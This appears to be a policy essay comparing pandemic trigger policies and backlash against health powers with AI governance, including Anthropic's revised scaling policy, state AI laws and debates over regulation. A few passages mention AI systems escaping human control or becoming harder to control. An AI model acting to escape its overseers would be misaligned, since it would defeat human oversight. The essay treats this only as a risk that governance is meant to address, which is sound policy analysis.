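However, the worst regret depends on which worlds the planners include. Suppose someone adds a catastrophic virus that causes harm of 500 under advice, 300 under the strict start and 100 under a long lockdown. The worst regrets become 400, 200 and 38, so the long lockdown looks best, however unlikely the new world is. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where people disagree about whether to include human extinction. Regret is most useful for finding a policy that compromises among worlds everyone takes seriously.

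### Why pandemic triggers failed

Many governments had staged systems of restrictions during the pandemic, but few had real triggers.

| System | What officials monitored | What changed the level |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's four alert levels, from March 2020 | Spread of the virus, testing capacity, compliance, economic effects | Cabinet's judgement |
| Austin's five stages, from May 2020 | Average daily hospital admissions over a week | Published thresholds, with some discretion |
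| England's three tiers, from October 2020 | Case rates and pressure on hospitals | Ministers' judgement, after talks with local leaders |
| Germany's "emergency brake", from April 2021 | New cases per 100,000 people over a week | The law, automatically |

New Zealand's alert levels, which Jacinda Ardern introduced on 21 March 2020, made it clear what people should do. When the country moved to the top level four days later, people could look up the rules. But no published number determined when the level would change.

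Late data were a problem for every system. A new restriction takes time to reduce hospital admissions, because people who are already infected will still fall ill. Officials therefore need to act well before hospitals are full:

highest safe trigger = capacity / 2^(delay / doubling time)

If hospitals can take 100 admissions a day, admissions double every week and a restriction takes 10 days to work, the restriction has to start before admissions pass 37 a day. If slow reporting stretches the delay to 21 days, that threshold falls to about 12. If a more infectious variant makes admissions double every five days, the threshold for a 10-day delay is 25, so one that was safe in summer might be dangerous by winter. Shortly before England introduced its tiers, officials discovered that a spreadsheet problem had left 15,841 cases out of the national figures.

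Austin, Texas, handled delay better than most. Haoxiang Yang, Lauren Ancel Meyers and colleagues at the University of Texas helped the city choose thresholds for new hospital admissions, which rise before intensive care fills up. They used simulations to find triggers that would protect intensive care with the fewest days of strict measures. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, they reported that other plausible triggers would have led the city to act too late or close too much. The researchers were evaluating a system they had helped to design, and their result assumes that the public complies. When Austin returned to its highest alert stage in August 2021, the city could not require masks or restrict businesses, because the state's governor had barred local governments from doing so.

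Politicians also moved thresholds that became inconvenient. In October 2021 Ardern's government announced that New Zealand would leave the alert levels once 90 per cent of eligible people in every health district were fully vaccinated. A month later it set a date in early December instead, although many districts were still short of the target. That was probably sensible, since a few slow districts could have kept Auckland under restrictions for months, but it taught people that the government's thresholds were negotiable. In England, ministers and the mayor of Greater Manchester argued about compensation for days before the region entered the top tier in October 2020. With a published threshold, the restrictions could have started while the two sides were still negotiating.

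Rules for relaxing restrictions were even rarer than rules for tightening them. The UK entered its first lockdown without an exit plan, and ministers took more than three weeks to announce five tests for lifting it. The tests set no numerical thresholds, and one required confidence that no second peak would overwhelm the health service. In May the government added an alert scale that linked level three to a gradual relaxing of restrictions, but England began reopening primary schools on 1 June, while the country was still at level four.

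The UK's plan for leaving its last lockdown, in February 2021, was much better. It had four steps at least five weeks apart, because the effects of each step took about four weeks to show in the data and people needed a week's notice of the next. Ministers gave the earliest date for each step and said they would delay if the evidence was bad. When Delta spread, they postponed the final step by four weeks. The plan's tests still had no numerical thresholds, but the minimum gaps stopped ministers from relaxing restrictions again before they could see the results of the previous step.

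In March 2021, German state leaders agreed to tighten restrictions wherever weekly cases passed 100 per 100,000, but some did not fully apply the agreement. Parliament then tried to remove this discretion by making the rule automatic. Restrictions began after three days above 100 and ended after five working days below it. This stopped politicians from ignoring their own trigger, but it is hard to tell how much it reduced infections, because cases peaked within days of the law taking effect, too soon for the law to be the cause.

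### Triggers that AI companies write for themselves

Frontier safety frameworks are trigger policies too. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Mengesha describes the triggers at three leading developers: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

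These frameworks cover most of the five steps of an adaptive policy. Their main weakness is that the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, even though it loses money if the model has. This is like letting each bar owner count local infections during the pandemic and decide whether bars should close.

Mengesha gives other reasons for companies to avoid precise triggers. A trigger that fires too easily damages the framework's credibility and creates pressure to relax it, while one that fires too late lets harm build up. Vague commitments also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

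### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, the company adopted a third version of the policy, which removed the commitment.

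Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety regulation. The third was that some of the safeguards needed for more dangerous models were beyond any one company. RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

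Competition was a large part of Anthropic's argument. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. He thinks the policy had worked best when it set ambitious but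 achievable goals, such as making it much harder to trick models into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards, publish a risk report every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. The policy still provides for delays in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the evidence about competitors needed to tell whether either situation applies.

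Anthropic also changed its next threshold for automated AI research, according to Williams and Freund. The threshold had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which had been the threshold after that.

Most of the critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that people had relied on them and that the change makes future cooperation harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still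 wants the company held to account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, says he never believed in the policy at all.

Anthropic's defenders point out that the old commitment was never absolute. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second, from 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. This weakens the accusation of a sudden betrayal, but the condition for using the escape clause had not been met. Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that the situation in which careful developers fall behind reckless ones "has not yet arisen", so the February decision changed the rules rather than applying an exception they already contained.

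Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked Anthropic's policy update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

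Karnofsky's account of the pressure is convincing, and it resembles what happened to thresholds in the pandemic. When a measurement is ambiguous and the consequence is enormous, the people who would bear the consequence will look for reasons to read the measurement favourably. Anthropic responded by removing the consequence and continuing to measure. It could instead have kept a smaller automatic consequence, such as a month's delay, and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge every developer's safety arguments, but it says few organisations are ready to do so yet.

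Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently in July. By the company's own account, the new approach has had at least one success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of outside testers.

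The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in November, is harder for the critics to explain. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to count, but the delay shows that the company will sometimes slow down without a binding commitment. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. He hasn't said what would satisfy the company, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether evidence or competition drove the decision. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but again he doesn't name the evidence that would convince it.

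### Applying these methods to AI

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends adaptive governance for AI, drawing on climate and environmental policy. It stresses that regulators need current information about what AI systems can do, and that a sudden change in one system may spread quickly to others. It calls several frameworks adaptive even though their authors merely expect to revise them, including the US standards agency's voluntary guide to AI risks, a self-described "living document". Anthropic used the same phrase for its scaling policy. A document that its authors can change at any time is flexible, but it is adaptive in the stricter sense only if they have said what evidence would change it and in which direction.

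Mengesha proposes a way to make such statements public, or at least visible to the people who would need to coordinate. A government body would maintain a library of AI emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then find gaps before a crisis, for instance if three companies all planned to rely on the same laboratory. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Ignoring a threshold would then cost them money, but someone would still have to decide whether the company had reached it. With thresholds as ambiguous as Anthropic's, companies would probably contest every forfeited bond in court.

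Hardly anyone has used these computer methods for AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that forecasts of AI progress have multiplied, but reports no known examples of computational modelling that explores many futures without assigning them probabilities. The AI Futures Project's model would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could test each proposed rule, such as a 60-day wait before using a new model for research, under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it achieves nothing. A legislature could then write the law to require a review if those conditions appeared. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that working through several models together can also repair communication between experts, politicians and the public. People who reject each other's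 forecasts may still agree about when a rule would fail.

### Resilience, and harms that leave no time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential case against drastic early restrictions. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they reject policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules, but there are no similar past cases or precise models for AI, so experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own main assumptions proved wrong. This is close to the aim of robust decision making.

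The first recommendation is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and pay researchers with opposing views to design studies together. Officials should also consider how much evidence a new policy would produce. This goes further than the usual response to what AI experts call the evidence dilemma, because it treats the shortage of evidence as something governments can fix.

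They also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Many of the measures they suggest would be useful whether AI progresses slowly or quickly. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that institutions should be ready to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee.

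People who fear catastrophe can accept almost all of this. The disagreement is mainly about measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The clearest example is publishing the weights of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the risk and recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while preparing to change course. But an adaptive policy needs a first step that officials can reverse, and publishing weights is permanent. A government could still publish weights in stages, starting with models whose dangers are well understood.

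A broader difficulty is Mengesha's point that AI failures may leave too little time to learn from them. Adaptation can prevent a harm only if:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time for the response to work

Suppose it takes two months to notice a problem, six months for a legislature to act and two months for companies to comply. The warning then has to come at least ten months before the harm. AI models took eight months to go from first beating the UK AI Security Institute's easy test network to reliably beating its hardest one. If the legislature had agreed on the trigger and the response beforehand, the decision might take a week, and the whole process a little over four months. That is a strong reason to write triggers early, although doing so doesn't help with a harm that arrives without warning.

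Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against ordinary bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, would also work against terrorists who use AI. That is largely true of controls that stop an attack. If an attack succeeded, vaccines would be the main defence, and even the exceptionally fast Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to arrive in 2020. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience and that the US federal government is bad at routine policymaking. If so, a country that rejects emergency restrictions because it plans to be resilient may end up with neither restrictions nor resilience.

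Those who expect the worst harms to arrive suddenly can also use an adaptive policy, but with a much stricter first step. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race "come what may", they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without falling behind. This plan has an objective, a first action and a condition for relaxing it, which is more than the UK had when it locked down in March 2020. But the condition depends on reading another government's intentions, which is at least as hard as testing a model. Before starting such a pause, a president would need to say what China would have to do, and by when, for the pause to end.

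## Political backlash against perceived overreach

Officials can adjust rules as the evidence changes only while they have the power to make them. Since 2021, many American health officials have lost powers they used against Covid-19, and many of the laws that removed those powers will also apply to the next disease.

### What American health officials can no longer do

Medical Xpress (2021) reported that by September 2021, legislators in more than half of US states had taken powers away from health officials. At least 17 states had banned Covid vaccine mandates or vaccine passports, or made them easier to avoid, and at least nine had banned or limited mask mandates. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution to end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless legislators extend it.

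Counts of these laws vary because researchers count different things. From January 2021 to 20 May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority and enacted 191, according to *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). Of those 191 laws, 65 reduced emergency authority, 17 expanded it and 163 regulated its use, with some laws in more than one group. Stanford Health Policy (2024) describes all but 17 of the 191 as constraints, which is too loose because a law regulating a power may only require officials to explain their orders. On 20 May 2022, 21 states had a law in force limiting executive authority over health emergencies, and 14 of them limited governors, state agencies and local officials alike, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Nearly half of all states have now passed laws limiting authority* (2022).

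Some of the limits on public health powers are severe. In the next pandemic, Ohio's health officials won't be able to close a school or business even if it is the centre of an outbreak, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023). North Dakota's officials can't order people to wear masks. Stein (2026) reports in NPR's *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses* that Kansas and Utah have weakened the power to quarantine people who may be infected and to isolate those who are ill. Fifteen laws in 11 states restrict the declaration of a health emergency, which officials need to bring in extra staff and suspend ordinary procedures.

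In Idaho, a law against Covid rules led to a much broader one. In 2023 the state banned nearly all Covid vaccine requirements. ProPublica reports that a campaigner named Manookian reasoned that legislators who had done this for one disease could do it for all, and in 2024 she wrote a bill to that effect. The governor vetoed it, then signed a revised version in 2025. It bars health departments, employers and schools from requiring a test, treatment or vaccine unless federal law requires it, according to Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025).

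### Whether the states removed the right powers

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues examined 65 laws that 24 states had passed by April 2023 and whose restrictions outlast the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of these laws address the complaints about 2020 much better than others.

| What the laws restrict | States | Does the pandemic record justify it? |
|---|---|---|
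| Limits on religious gatherings | 11 | Often. In November 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's rules, which capped some congregations at 10 people but set no cap for many shops |
| Closing businesses | 7 | Partly. Some closures lasted too long, but closing crowded indoor businesses probably slowed the first wave |
| Mask mandates | 5 | Weakly. Masks burden people less than closures, and Ruhm's comparison of states linked mask rules to fewer deaths |
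| Vaccine requirements | 4 | Partly. Mandates cost people their jobs, but Ruhm linked them to fewer deaths too |

Cutting quarantine and isolation powers is harder to justify. Some Covid quarantines went too far, as the English school trial suggested, but isolating one person with Ebola is a very narrow restriction and not what made people furious in 2020. Ohio's limit on closing schools addresses one of the worst harms of the pandemic. But local school boards often decided to keep schools closed, and taking the power from health officials would not have reopened those schools.

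Some other new laws require officials to explain their orders, and others end a governor's emergency declaration sooner unless legislators confirm it. These laws deal more directly with the complaint that officials governed alone for too long. Mello and her colleagues think some of them could help, and that anger about how officials used their discretion should lead to "procedural checks" rather than the loss of essential tools. James Hodge, a health-law professor at Arizona State University, told Stein he was "fine with" new accountability for the most restrictive measures.

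There is good evidence that anger at restrictions helped these laws pass, since many of them name masks or Covid vaccines and their sponsors campaigned against both. But anger does not explain well which states acted. The *Washington Post* found that at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, had limited health powers by March 2023. Democratic governors had kept stay-at-home orders longest, so many states cut powers that their own officials had used relatively lightly. The study summarised in *COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments from Enacting* (2023) concluded that party politics mattered more than opposition to particular measures. It also found higher Covid death rates in the states that limited powers, but this is weak evidence that the limits caused deaths, because many of those states also had low vaccination rates.

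Courts also removed some powers, though plaintiffs rarely won. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* warns that a ruling against Covid vaccine requirements could also affect childhood vaccine requirements, which have so far been more durable. Florida's leaders spent months trying to make it the first state to drop some school vaccine mandates, but the effort had stalled by the end of April 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

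### The occupation in Wellington

On 8 February 2022 a convoy inspired by Canadian truckers reached Wellington, and protesters camped on the grounds of New Zealand's parliament for just over three weeks. Their main demand was an end to vaccine mandates. On 25 February the High Court ruled the mandate for police and defence staff unlawful, which gave their complaint some legal support. Police cleared the camp on 2 March in a violent confrontation in which tents burned and protesters threw paving stones.

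Three weeks later the government announced that most mandates would end on 4 April. Jacinda Ardern had already said that mandates would ease after the Omicron peak, so the protest may not have been the reason.

Winston Peters, the leader of the populist party New Zealand First, had visited the camp. His party won no seats in 2020 and eight in 2023, when it joined the new coalition. The coalition agreement promised a wider Covid inquiry and an end to the remaining vaccine mandates. The royal commission's second phase is therefore a documented result of political opposition to the Covid response.

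The effect on votes is much less certain. In 2023 voters' main concern was the cost of living, and three small parties closely associated with opposition to Covid rules won less than 2 per cent combined. *#election2026* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the government's response to the inquiry was still a campaign issue in August 2026. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) reports that New Zealand First won 12 seats that year and the coalition won 65 of 130. But Labour, which had imposed the mandates, narrowly won the largest share of the party vote. A lasting revolt against the Covid response would probably have hurt Labour more.

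### Limits in the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 22, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to change a country's laws or force a country to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or "implement lockdowns". Countries must report on how they carry out the agreement, but the mechanism for helping them comply must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations.

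The WHO has never had the power to order a lockdown, so Article 22 took nothing away from it. Gript, an Irish outlet sympathetic to the treaty's critics, claims that negotiators removed stronger provisions from earlier drafts after criticism from governments and lawyers. The critics had some reason to worry, because in 2022 several governments proposed removing the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations in a separate treaty, the International Health Regulations. Negotiators later dropped the idea. But governments guard their sovereignty in most treaties, and nobody has shown how much of Article 22 is due to anger about Covid.

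The agreement is not yet in force. At least 60 countries must join first, and in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, Greenup and Morich (2025) expect this could take years. Countries can't sign until negotiators finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them. The WHO's members have set a deadline of May 2027 for the annex but could finish it at a special session in 2026. Disputes over who gets vaccines are delaying the agreement more than those over lockdowns.

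### How resentment becomes law

Suppose a mandate covers 100,000 workers, causes 1,000 of them to lose their jobs and prevents 100 deaths. The 1,000 know what they lost, and many will still be angry at the next election. Nobody, including the survivors, can tell which 100 people the mandate saved. The people who lose most from a rule therefore have a stronger reason to organise than those who gain.

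A threat also looks smaller once a policy has reduced it:

apparent benefit = deaths people think would have happened − deaths that did happen

If 500 people would have died without restrictions and 50 died with them, the restrictions saved 450 lives. A voter who sees the 50 deaths and guesses that 80 people would have died without restrictions will think they saved only 30. Voters can also overestimate the benefit, because a government can claim credit for preventing a disaster that would not have happened.

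Anger at a policy lasts longer when its opponents gain office. Bhattacharya's move from lockdown critic to head of the NIH is the best-known example. Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar at Georgetown University, told Stein that many state health commissioners are no longer "traditional public health people". Once a legislature has removed a power, restoring it takes another vote, which few politicians will want to hold between emergencies.

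### Whether fear of AI would create permanent emergency rule

In a January 2026 essay for the Brownstone Institute, a leading critic of lockdowns, the economist Roger Bate argued that fear of AI could lead to "permanent emergency governance" over computing power, research and information.

Bate's argument holds even if AI is extremely dangerous. Governments and international bodies are the most likely to have the power to stop AI developers, so the greater the danger, the more power they will need. But officials who think they are preventing a catastrophe have strong reasons not to admit mistakes. If no disaster occurs, they can say their policy worked, and if the evidence is secret, outsiders can't check. Companies at least face lawsuits, competitors and damage to their reputations when they fail. Bate fears that a system of control created in a panic could be harder to undo than the technology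 itself.

Evidence from the pandemic supports some of this. The Coronavirus Act's detention power was renewed more than once, and officials were slow to accept that the virus was airborne. AI could make the problem worse, because officials guarding against a system that does not exist yet can always say that the danger is still to come.

Bate also writes that authorities rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. But most Covid restrictions in democracies ended within about two years, and American state legislatures went on to remove powers that officials had held long before 2020. Officials in those states may now have too little power for the next emergency.

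If the UK Covid-19 Inquiry is right that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened or replaced the March 2020 lockdown, denying governments limited powers at the start of an emergency makes drastic ones more likely later. An AI regulator that can't inspect a model or pause one risky project may do nothing until the only remaining option is to shut down a whole company.

This finding depends on a counterfactual. It also doesn't address Bate's point about admitting error, because a government that acts early can still keep a rule too long. Expiry dates are a better safeguard against that.

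### The fight over state AI laws

In AI policy, the federal government began fighting restrictions before it had imposed many of its own. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The aim is pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules. During the pandemic, some states used pre-emption to stop cities from adopting stricter health measures than the state's.

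Trump justified his executive order on state AI laws by citing the race with China and the burden of differing state rules, so any link to resentment about Covid is speculation. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some from Republicans. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require developers of large models to hire independent auditors. The White House had said it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud, which suggests that it expected attacking them to be unpopular.

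In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which contained safety and testing requirements, with a weaker law based mainly on notifying people. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both challenged the original in court, but no court had ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Federal pressure may have contributed, but businesses had objected to the original law from the start.

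Congress has considered narrower pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, wanted to let states keep laws that protect people better than federal law does. Her party is set to control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which makes a ban on stronger state laws less likely.

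### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that large companies with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

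Sacks has a point about fixed costs, but whether small companies would pay them depends on the threshold legislators set. In October he objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $5 million in six years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover much smaller companies. Sacks conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Legislators could address much of his objection by raising the threshold regularly, although small models that anyone can download and modify carry risks of their own.

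The charge explains Amodei's motives less well, because a wait before using each new model for research would delay Anthropic as well as its rivals. The wait could still protect the leading companies from new competitors, so people should judge the proposal by its effects.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without letting officials block a product. But it works through lawsuits after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

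### Anger at too little regulation

Pressure for stricter rules has also grown. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. That month *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the decline of a political fund that had launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. The fund had received no new donations in the latest quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a staff backlash. Hashim and Irwin are hardly neutral, and their newsletter's reporting had helped provoke that backlash. They attribute the fund's troubles partly to its partisan tactics, so the decline does not reflect public opinion alone.

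In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and calls for reform followed. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Whether or not it was, VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Congress had still passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

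Local opposition to data centres is older than this autumn's alarm about AI. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American projects that faced delays or cancellation amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and land. They may welcome a slower AI industry without a view on whether a model could escape human control, so their protests are weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules.

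### Which AI rules would provoke a reversal

| Measure | Who would feel it directly | Likelihood of reversal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a widely used AI system | Millions of users | Highest | Reactions to Covid closures and mandates, but no AI case |
| Broad duties on companies that build or use AI for everyday decisions | Many businesses | High | Colorado weakened its law |
| Delaying or halting training | A few rich companies | Uncertain | Lobbying, but no law of this kind to observe |
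| Audits, incident reports and protections for children | Mostly developers | Lowest | Illinois's near-unanimous vote and the White House's exemption for child protection |

The ranking is tentative because the AI evidence comes from a few American laws less than three years old. The pandemic evidence covers many more people, but they were reacting to limits on their own work, bodies and worship. A halt to AI training would initially affect few voters, so AI companies would have to fight it through lobbying and the courts. The companies might win more public support if customers lost a product they already used.

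Florida's experience suggests that familiar rules are harder to remove. Every American state requires some vaccinations for school, and most parents grew up with them. AI rules have no such history, so opponents have their best chance of reversing them in the first few years, when the rules may have prevented harm that nobody can see.
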